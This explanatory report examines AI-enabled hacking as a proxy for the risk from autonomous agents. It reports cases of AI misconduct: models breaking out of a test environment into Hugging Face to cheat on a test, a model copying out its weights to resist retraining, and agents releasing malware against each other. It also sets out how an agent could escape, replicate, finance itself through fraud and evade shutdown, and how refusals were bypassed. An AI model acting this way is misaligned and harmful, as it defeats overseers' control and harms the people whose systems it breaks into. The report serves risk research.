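# AI-enabled hacking as a proxy for the risk from autonomous AI agents

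## What does it mean to call AI hacking a proxy for autonomous agent risk?

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Since about 2024, governments and AI companies have ranked it among the most serious risks from advanced AI. One explanation is that it combines two older worries. People may use AI to attack computers, and AI systems working on their own may break into computers without anyone asking them to. On this view, hacking is an observable, testable proxy for the danger that autonomous AI systems will escape human control, which is much harder to observe.

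Two intrusions illustrate the worries about AI-enabled hacking and autonomous agents. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, detected a spying campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. People chose the targets and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Their assignment was to hack, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as a warning about loss of control.

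Both cases count as cyber risk because the label depends on the act. In each, an AI system exploited software flaws, collected login credentials and took private data, and the victims faced much the same clean-up regardless of who had wanted the break-in. Some definitions also depend on motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, defines hacking in its glossary as exploiting weaknesses to gain unauthorised access, disrupt operations or extract information. That definition doesn't mention intent, but the glossary defines a cyberattack as a "malicious attempt". Under a strict reading of these definitions, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face but did not carry out a cyberattack.

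### Terms

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. This makes weights worth stealing, and it also means that an AI system could in principle copy itself to another machine by copying its weights there.

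Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. The 2025 spying campaign was misuse, even though its operators stepped in at only perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion. An agent can work almost alone and still do what its operator wants, so autonomy by itself is not loss of control.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. An uncontrolled agent is an AI agent acting outside the control of its developer or operator, whatever the cause. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, requiring that control be extremely costly or impossible to regain. The July 2026 intrusion does not meet their definition because the two companies stopped it. People who describe such cases as loss of control mean something milder than the scenarios in the *International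 AI Safety Report*, and arguments go wrong when the two sides use the term in these different senses.

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, which ranges from finding a single flaw to carrying out a whole intrusion. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that it requires writing attack code, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading the people and programs that watch for intruders.

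They also separated capability, what a system can do if it tries, from propensity, how likely it is to try. A human attacker already intends to break in and needs only a capable model that will cooperate. The 2025 attackers had to trick Claude into cooperating by posing as a security firm and splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. With an uncontrolled agent, no person intends the break-in, so the propensity has to come from the model itself or from how people trained it and set it to work.

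### One capability for two kinds of harm

The proxy view combines three separate claims. The conceptual claim is that the same capability is useful to both human attackers and uncontrolled agents. The historical claim is that this overlap explains why cyber risk became more prominent in AI policy between 2024 and 2026. The measurement claim is that hacking tests indicate how much risk autonomous agents pose. A reader could accept the conceptual claim without accepting the other two.

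The conceptual claim is the oldest. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, stated it in general form in May 2023. They wrote that people could deliberately misuse skills such as cyber offence, and that misaligned systems, which tend to act against human intentions, could use the same skills to cause harm without anyone misusing them. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. Their list of dangerous capabilities has separate entries for cyber offence and "self-proliferation", but much of the second also involves hacking. A self-proliferating model might escape through a flaw in the system it runs on, raise money with ransomware and copy out its own weights. It might also win over an engineer or earn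 money from online piecework, neither of which requires hacking.

In November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that substantial risks may arise from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This statement is weaker than the one by Shevlane and colleagues because it links misuse and control problems to both fields and does not single out hacking as the field where the two problems overlap.

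Later versions of the argument are more specific about hacking and more guarded about agents. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wrote a paper for a July 2025 roundtable that appears in the group's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). It covers attacks that people direct and ends with a scenario Stephenson labels speculative, in which AI models hack to acquire resources and copy out their own weights. By May 2026, the argument could draw on an experiment. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models anyone can download could already break into simple targets and set up working copies of themselves there. The paper describes two threats based on this result. States and criminals have obvious reasons to want such a tool. A rogue agent could use it too, though current systems may lack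 any lasting motive to replicate, and the most capable models would first have to obtain their own weights and a lot of hardware.

The plainest statement of how AI hacking relates to autonomous agent risk comes from *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written in August 2026 by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. "A model can be dangerous without being misaligned", Musheno wrote, and it can also be misaligned without being dangerous. It may obediently help a criminal, for example, or break rules in an attempt to be helpful. The two risks "can converge" when an autonomous model carries out significant parts of a harmful operation in pursuit of goals its operators did not intend. Musheno's example is the Hugging Face intrusion. This single case leaves open how often the risks converge and how much of cyber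 risk that convergence accounts for.

The conceptual claim would gain support from experiments in which the same steps serve both an attacker's purpose and an agent's, and from incidents in which agents, unprompted, use methods that criminals use. It would be weaker if uncontrolled agents could usually get what they need by other means, such as permissions people had already given them, or if the skills turned out to differ in practice. For example, surviving for months on stolen servers might take abilities that a quick data theft does not.

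Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place (money, staff, infrastructure, access) and AI adding more. This suggests a further qualification. An intelligence service starts high up, but an escaped agent would start with very little besides its skills, so the same hacking ability could leave the two at very different distances from serious harm.

### The historical claim and its rival

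Nobody appears to have argued the historical claim in full, and as an interpretation it needs support. The closest argument is in responses to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI drew a lesson about loss of control from it and added that others may deliberately use the same capabilities to attack. But those responses interpret a single event in July 2026, late in the period in question. CSIS does explain why cyber threats have arrived sooner than other AI dangers, but its reasons are unrelated to overlap; hacking happens entirely online, and AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

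The claim also has a problem with timing. The Bletchley text shows that governments already held both worries about cybersecurity in 2023, so the overlap alone cannot explain a later rise. Either agents must have become good enough to make the second worry practical, or policymakers must have begun to take it seriously. In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar complained in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI risk advocates and military AI ethicists alike had paid "too little attention" to the loss-of-control risks of autonomous cyber weapons. If they were right, the overlap was not yet influencing much policy halfway through the period.

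The rival explanation is that cyber risk rose because people attack computers with AI. Criminals and governments already had motives, targets and methods, AI made the work faster and cheaper, and AI companies caught them using it. An official could find that alarming without any theory of machine behaviour. Because this explanation assumes less than the historical claim does, anyone defending the historical claim has to show what the rival explanation leaves unexplained.

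Concern about AI hacking ran ahead of measured harm, but this is weaker evidence for the historical claim than it might seem, because policymakers can worry about future misuse as easily as about future loss of control. Participants at the July 2025 roundtable broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", the Federation of American Scientists reported. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI, but could not establish whether it had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

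*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, raises an objection similar to the rival view. It argues that public debate increasingly describes AI cyber capabilities in terms of the machine's intent, when the focus should be on the intent of the human owner. It attributes much of the near-term risk to poor containment and careless deployment, which organisations can fix on their own infrastructure. Yet the objection also gives the historical claim some support. If the debate really had moved towards machine intent by August 2026, then worry about uncontrolled agents was shaping how people talked about cyber risk, whether or not they were right to worry.

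The evidence needed to settle the matter is mostly documentary. Supporting the historical claim requires laws, company frameworks and official statements, preferably from before July 2026, that raise the priority of cyber risk and give uncontrolled agents as a reason. Documents that raise it but mention only criminals and hostile states favour the rival claim. Some documents will be hard to classify. For example, Bengio and colleagues file cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, but their loss-of-control chapter refers back to cyberattacks when it discusses how an AI system might resist being shut down.

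Biological risk offers a rough comparison because it is closer to a pure misuse risk. CSIS notes that physical materials and laboratory work make it hard to argue that rogue agents will soon produce bioweapons. If the overlap matters, cyber risk should have risen more than biological risk, even after allowing for the different evidence of misuse in the two fields. That allowance is hard to make because hacking is digital, which would speed up misuse as well.

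### What a hacking test measures

The claim that hacking skill can be used to measure autonomous agent risk has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that hacking skill is one ingredient of the risk, worth testing along with others. The strong version is that a hacking score can substitute for tests of the other ingredients.

Current practice is closer to the weak version. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) scores cyber capability with knowledge questions, capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in which the solver must defeat a practice system's security to retrieve a hidden string) and tasks that require a working exploit. It scores self-replication separately, through steps such as retrieving weights and copying files between machines. But the capture-the-flag challenges are meant to measure "the practical assistance the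 model could provide to a human attacker". The framework therefore uses a measure of misuse to assess loss of control, and the measurement claim has to establish whether that is valid.

Bengio and colleagues give some reason to doubt that hacking is a good proxy. Their table of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control includes deception, situational awareness and autonomous replication but not hacking, though they say the list is not exhaustive. They also say that loss of control requires more than capability: the system must have a harmful propensity and be in a setting that gives it access and opportunity.

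The measurement claim holds only if hacking scores predict how well models replicate or evade oversight, and how often they overstep their instructions, better than a measure of general ability does. Otherwise the scores may only reflect that stronger models are stronger at everything. Models with equal hacking skill that behave very differently would be evidence against the claim, and OpenAI has already reported one result of this kind. After the July 2026 intrusion, it measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during the same hacking test. That propensity could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Neither changes the model's weights, so its underlying skill was presumably the same in both conditions.

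## Why would an AI system acting outside human control need to hack?

An uncontrolled agent most needs to hack at the start, if its weights are on a developer's well-guarded computers and nobody is willing to copy them out. After that, it could get most of what it needs by renting it, earning it or persuading people to provide it, though theft would often be quicker. A model whose weights are already public doesn't need to hack its way out of a developer's computers. So how much hacking matters depends a good deal on how the agent became uncontrolled. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptocurrency and AI, gives two possibilities: someone deliberately releases an agent built to keep running, or an ordinary agent escapes its sandbox (the isolated computing environment meant to contain it) and copies itself.

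Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI, argued in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) that the key question about misalignment is whether a model can steal its own weights by copying them to a server its owner doesn't control. By Leike's definition, a developer controls a model if the developer can take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. For the near future, that roughly means the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once a copy runs somewhere else, the developer depends on the cooperation of whoever owns the machine, and tracking down every backup is probably impossible.

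In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a model's ability to make money, use it to get computing power, install and improve copies of itself on new systems, and change approach when a strategy fails. The money could come from "freelance work or cybercrime". They deliberately did not require a model to escape by itself, because they wanted the definition to cover models whose weights someone had leaked or stolen.

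None of their twelve test tasks requires exploiting a software flaw. The closest to an intrusion is a phishing task, in which the agent has to trick a student into giving up a university password. Other tasks include creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open model on a rented server. How much hacking the threat involved depended partly on who defined it, and Anthropic's version gave hacking a bigger part. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that Anthropic also measured progress towards exploiting security flaws and deceiving people.

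METR extended the argument in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which examined how large a population of such agents could become. METR found no decisive barrier to their multiplying on a large scale. It based this conclusion on how the agents could get money, hardware and places to hide, and assumed that the model weights had already got out somehow.

### Leaving the developer's computers

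Leike saw three ways for a model to escape. It could persuade an employee to copy its weights, trick one into doing so, or exploit flaws in the systems that hold them. Only the last is hacking in the technical sense. Which is easiest depends on the developer, because a model can target more people if more staff have direct access to the weights. Shevlane and colleagues describe a slower method in their entry on cyber offence. A model used as a coding assistant could plant subtle bugs in the code it writes and exploit them later, using its permission to write code to prepare a hack.

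Escaping a sandbox is much easier than escaping with the weights. A contributor to *but have the weights left the server*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong about the Hugging Face intrusion, says that developers almost certainly run the model on one computer, the software that manages the agent on a second, and the agent's commands on a third. An agent that breaks out of the third computer may reach the internet, but its weights are still on the first. To take them, it would have to break into a better-guarded system and get a very large amount of data past limits on outgoing traffic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte.

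Another contributor to the discussion doubts that an agent would have to move the model's weights off the developer's servers. The agent could move only its managing software to an outside machine, then use stolen login credentials to keep calling the model on those servers. If the public could buy access to the model, the agent could pay for it instead. This is a weaker kind of independence than Leike had in mind, because the developer can still cancel the credentials or close the account, and the agent would then need new ones. But the agent would avoid the hardest step, copying the weights out, and a developer that checked only for copied weights would not detect it.

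Hacking is close to a requirement for a closed model with no human helper. It is unnecessary for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) or for a model that a spy has stolen or an employee has leaked.

### Finding computing power and installing a copy

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors for training but only a few to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the largest open model it tested ran on two processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and the smaller ones ran on a single older processor, which rents for $1 to $2.

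An agent with money could therefore rent what it needs, but it lacks an identity, and cloud computing companies check their customers' identities. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass these checks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) had also listed them among the main remaining obstacles.

An AI agent could get some of what it needs without hacking. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that whoever holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet controls it, with no named person behind it, and that some services already sell computing power and model access for cryptocurrency. METR thought that agents could probably get past basic customer checks by using shell companies. Agents might also buy ordinary gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about 10 per cent of the computing power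 then available for running AI models. An agent can also get people to do what it can't. Grey and Segerie describe a test in which a model persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

An agent that breaks into someone else's server needs neither the money nor the identity required to rent one. But few servers are suitable, because the machine must have the right processors, be reachable from the internet and have a flaw that the agent can exploit. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. How much hacking helps at this step depends on how well cloud providers check their customers' identities, since stricter checks would make hacking relatively more attractive to an agent that cannot rent.

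Installing the copy takes no hacking once the agent has legitimate access. Moving the files, installing the software that runs the model, and checking that the model responds are routine system administration. Leike thought the model would need only enough skill to install and debug stolen or open-source code, and expected everything after the escape to be easier than the escape itself because many more people can do it.

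### Paying the bills

Qu and colleagues write the financial condition as an inequality. Expected revenue over some period must at least equal the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work.

At the rental prices above, running a single older processor all week costs $168 to $336, and the two-processor setup costs $840 to $1,344. Qu and colleagues cite one person's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which might just cover the cheaper machine before any other costs. This is one self-reported case, so it shows only that an agent could conceivably earn roughly enough honestly. But on the Remote Labor Index, a broader 2025 benchmark built from real freelance projects, an agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the work to standard. Agents have improved quickly since,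 and Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable in only some narrow line of work.

Crime looks more lucrative, and METR based its income estimate on it. In a business email compromise scam, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to divert a payment. METR calculated that agents with 5 per cent of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the prices above, even $100 million a year would rent roughly 5,700 to 11,400 of the cheaper processors around the clock, and each could run a copy of a small model. But METR assumed the 5 per cent share and did not forecast that agents would win it. They would have to compete with existing criminals and get past banks that already look for this fraud.

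These scams depend mainly on deception. Breaking into a mailbox helps, but a convincing message from a lookalike address can be enough. An agent could finance itself through crime and still score poorly on a test of finding software flaws, so such tests could miss part of the threat.

An agent might also start by earning money honestly and later change. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent built to maximise revenue would drift into spam or fraud if those paid better, though they think training in legal and ethical limits would make this less likely. They assume that a developer set the agent's goal. This drift requires only a profit target and nobody checking how the agent meets it, so it could happen without any wish to survive or escape.

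### Surviving attempts at shutdown

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent's lineage survives if new copies start faster than people shut down old ones. Hacking can help by supplying machines for new copies and by obstructing the people trying to regain control. Ordinary concealment may work just as well. METR considered a hypothetical decentralised network of computing clusters and, after speaking to specialists, concluded that agents could probably hide most of the clusters if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

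Some copies might survive because nobody is looking for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that keep consuming resources and acting in an organisation's name after it believes it has switched them off. Once they spread across many organisations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

Barnett cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, on governments' last-resort options, which include trying to shut down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding. Barnett raises these measures only for systems that could cause a catastrophe, and notes that some systems might copy themselves widely but be far from capable of large-scale harm.

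Leike expected an escaped model to fall behind, because it would probably lack the hardware and expertise to train better successors while its former owner kept releasing them. It might settle for paying its cloud bills through crime, and criminals might steal it if it neglected its own security. Leike thought this would not necessarily be catastrophic, but could still do a lot of harm, and that developers had to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet operate alone for as long as loss-of-control scenarios require, because they lost track of longer tasks and often failed to adapt to surprises. That judgement will quickly become outdated, since by the report's figures the length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

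METR's conclusion about hiding and Leike's about falling behind are compatible, because an agent could be very hard to remove and still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Whether it could cause one would depend mostly on its other skills.

### Two risks with a shared term

A simple decomposition shows where hacking skill enters each kind of risk:

- Misuse risk = chance that a person tries × chance of success with the AI's help × harm
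- Uncontrolled-agent risk = chance that the agent tries × its chance of success × harm

For both a person and an AI agent, success depends partly on hacking and partly on other things, such as money, accounts and staying hidden. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the hacking works 20 per cent of the time for either actor. The person is 50 per cent likely to try, the rest of their plan works 50 per cent of the time, and success does 100 units of harm. The agent is 1 per cent likely to try, the rest of its plan works 10 per cent of the time because it starts with so few resources, and success does 1,000 units of harm.

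| Invented case | Hacking works | Agent tries | Misuse risk | Uncontrolled-agent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 1% | 5 | 0.2 |
| Better hacking | 40% | 1% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Lower propensity | 20% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.02 |
| Both changes | 40% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.04 |

Doubling hacking skill doubles both risks, which illustrates the conceptual claim behind the proxy view. A change in the agent's propensity affects only the risk from the uncontrolled agent. The last row matters most for measurement because hacking skill has doubled, yet a tenfold fall in propensity has reduced the risk from the uncontrolled agent to a fifth of its starting level. Someone who tracked only the hacking score would correctly infer that the misuse risk had risen, but would wrongly infer the same about the risk from the uncontrolled agent. A tenfold fall in propensity is plausible, given that OpenAI measured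 a more than hundredfold fall after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The misuse line includes attacks that would have succeeded without AI. If the person's unaided chance of success were 4 per cent, 2 of the 5 units would exist without AI, and AI would add the other 3. Doubling the hacking term would raise the total from 5 to 10 and the amount added by AI from 3 to 8, so uplift (what AI adds to a person's existing abilities) can grow faster than the total.

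Multiplying the terms also oversimplifies. An agent that has public weights and earns enough to cover its expenses doesn't depend on hacking, so better hacking may add little to its chances. The terms can also influence each other, since a model that is good at breaking in may try it more often because it is more likely to succeed. If that effect is strong, hacking skill predicts more about agents than the table suggests.

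The rule of thumb that Shevlane and colleagues proposed assumes the worst about a model's propensity to cause harm. Before a developer deploys a model that counts as highly dangerous under that rule, they asked for both very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. A developer can use the rule to decide when to worry, but not to determine whether misuse or unintended behavior by the model is the larger risk.

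### Is hacking useful for almost any goal?

In theory, a capable agent with almost any goal would have a reason to hack, because hacking can supply computing power, money and access. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more resources and options, and it can't achieve much if somebody switches it off. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, trace this idea, known as instrumental convergence, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They also cite a 2021 mathematical result that, for agents that learn from rewards, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

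Hacking is plausibly useful for most goals, but it does not follow that agents will hack. Burglary would also be useful for most human goals, and most people who could commit it don't. An agent may have easier ways to get what it needs, and a break-in can attract attention that leads to its shutdown. Surviving until next year does not help with a task that ends in an hour. The mathematical result concerns what would be optimal, and training does not reliably produce agents that act optimally. Leike argued in 2023 that a model able to copy itself to outside servers will not necessarily choose to, so the developer has to show that it wouldn't.

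The limited evidence suggests that AI systems' propensity to preserve or replicate themselves depends heavily on circumstances. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The paper also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) interprets such tests as echoes of the old predictions and denies that they show any desire to stay alive. Uuk and colleagues assessed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found weak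 evidence for self-preservation. They had only two studies of autonomous replication, and the results conflicted.

Defenders of the argument can reply that these systems had little reason to look far ahead. Developers now train agents for longer tasks, and on a task that lasts weeks, it helps to stay switched on and hold more resources. It is reasonable to predict that this training will lead agents to seek both, but that is a prediction about propensity, so a hacking test can't confirm it.

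The argument is stronger for AI agents that hack as a shortcut to a goal than for agents that hack to survive on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get answers to a test. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a natural result of two familiar facts: AI models have cheated on tests for years, and they have recently become very good at hacking. The models were pursuing an ordinary goal and had no plan to survive on their own. To do that, an agent would have to keep seeking money, computers and ways to stay hidden long after its original task had ended, and a single break-in is weak evidence that it would.

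## Can AI agents break into computers and copy themselves?

Yes, AI agents have done both under laboratory conditions. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, showed that an AI agent could break into a computer, install a working copy of its own model there, and leave that copy to attack the next machine. The agents did this because the researchers told them to, and the targets were undefended and easy to break into. Later experiments in 2026 used cheaper hardware and bigger networks, which were also undefended.

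Earlier tests mostly looked at hacking and copying separately, or gave the agent access that it would otherwise have had to win for itself.

### Tests of the separate steps

The usual starting point is the 2023 tests by Kinniment and colleagues at METR, then known as ARC Evals. The four agents they built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks. The agents performed so poorly that it hardly mattered yet how one would survive on its own.

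*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that two AI systems, one of them built on Meta's Llama, could copy themselves without human help. Both were weaker than the flagship models from OpenAI and Google, which those companies had given the lowest risk rating for self-replication. The task was narrower than the title suggests, because the agent already had the use of the hardware and only had to copy its own files and start a second instance. That took roughly thirty steps, most of them the kind of command-line work that language models do well.

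Pan, Dai and colleagues, from the same group, followed this up in 2025. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the paper on Palisade's experiment, the follow-up's main result was that a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) replicated in 70 per cent of runs when it had direct access to the target machine. So models that anyone could download were already able to install copies of themselves. These tests did not address whether the models could also break into a machine that nobody had opened for them.

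In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on the separate skills they would need to copy themselves. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, set 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, copying onto new computers, and staying there. No model could do everything. AISI found that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by working through a cloud provider's ordering pages, but struggled to set up copies on it and keep their access. In one of the hardest tasks, an agent had to deploy copies across a network, and each copy then had to do the same.

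The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This can overstate how close it is to replicating itself, because the score counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time on a single attempt would pass about 52 per cent of the time. Replication also requires completing the steps in sequence, which is harder than completing any one of them. An agent that completes each of five steps 80 per cent of the time, with no chance to retry, completes all five about 33 per cent of the time. AISI warned that success on every component would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

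The 60 per cent that models reached by 2025 is a success rate on what AISI calls "simplified self-replication" tasks, and it doesn't measure the chance that a model could spread across the internet. AISI reported in December 2025 that several of the underlying abilities were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models still had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources.

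### Palisade's combined test

Palisade tested the break-in and the copying in a single task. In the basic version, a server ran two isolated environments, one containing the agent and the other a website with one security flaw. Palisade instructed the agent to take control of the second environment, find the login details, and set up the model there along with the software that lets it act as an agent. The agent had to find the flaw and choose how to exploit it, and no person intervened during a run.

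The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the website, obtaining a username and password, logging in, and gaining administrator control. The other four covered the copying: locating the model files, transferring the weights, starting the program that runs the model, and getting a reply from the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy replied.

The researchers tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first two percentage columns exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and the last column includes them.

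| Model | Gained administrator control | Working copy | Working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
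| GPT-5 | 96% | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

How often a model broke in had little to do with how often it produced a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target every time but almost never installed a copy. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 runs and transferred the weights in 20 of those, but never got the model running. Qwen3.6-27B broke in less often than either, though more than half of its break-ins ended in a working copy.

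This matters for using hacking as a proxy, since a test that stopped at administrator control would have ranked GPT-5 far above Qwen3.6-27B. The result is not decisive, though, because the targets were so easy that nearly every closed model got in, and the test could not separate good hackers from excellent ones. The set-ups also differed. The Qwen models passed the copying to a second agent that started with a clear memory, while the closed models did the whole job in one session with different software.

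Nearly all of the improvement over time was also in copying. Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent between its May 2025 and February 2026 models, and the rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33 per cent between August 2025 and March 2026. Break-in rates were already above 90 per cent at the start of both periods. As these success rates rose, Anthropic and OpenAI were dropping replication from the abilities that trigger their safeguards. Both have since released stronger models.

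Some of the remaining failures look fixable without a better model. Qwen3.5-122B gained administrator control in 30 runs, but the second agent found the model files in only 12. Runs that failed after the second agent had started usually did so because the agent ran out of working memory or a file transfer timed out. Palisade had not tuned its software for any of the Qwen models and expects better software to raise the success rates.

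The samples are small. With 48 runs, a measured rate of 33 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent. The range for Qwen3.5-122B is about 10 to 33 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the results are not enough to conclude that the smaller Qwen model is better at replicating itself.

### What the percentages leave out

Refusals make a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 runs, often describing the task as unauthorised access, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. Leaving those runs out is reasonable when estimating what a determined attacker could do with a model. The researchers could often get round the Qwen models' refusals by presenting the task as a security competition or a safety test, and anyone who holds an open model's weights can train the refusals away. Refusals are relevant to what an agent would do on its own initiative, but they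 are weak evidence, because a model that declines an instruction to break into a server might still decide to do so itself.

Every agent in the experiment was told to replicate and not to stop until it had succeeded, so the results measure capability. Other work gives hints about propensity. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and controlled a cluster of computers. Anthropic has since run an experiment, covered in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, in which three instances of Claude worked on the same code with competing goals and released self-replicating malware against one another. A small program that copies itself is very different from a model that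 copies itself, but the episode suggests that an agent pursuing an ordinary software task can release something that spreads.

The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own. The experiment fits that concern, since a criminal would give an agent the same instruction the researchers did.

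The targets were also much easier to break into than most real ones. Each website had one low-difficulty flaw, and each stored the login details for the whole server somewhere the attacker could reach once inside the site. Real websites rarely do that, so an intruder usually needs several more steps to get from the site to the server. The targets had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no software to detect intruders. The instructions also named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for one.

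The agents running on Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because the closed models ran on their developers' servers, out of the agents' reach. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one on a machine it has broken into. Palisade treats the figure as a rough upper estimate of what open models will do once they catch up, which seems fair. It is not evidence that Claude could take its own weights out of Anthropic's computers.

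In some runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent worked out without any suggestion that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them across. Downloading an open model's weights from a public website avoids one of the more conspicuous parts of the process, a large transfer between two machines that have no reason to communicate.

### Copies that make copies

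To test whether a copy could copy itself again, the researchers saved the state of each compromised machine and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target with a different flaw. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If the steps were independent and each allowed one attempt, all three would succeed about once in 900 tries. The targets differed, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation. Copies still broke into their targets at high rates, and most failures again came during copying.

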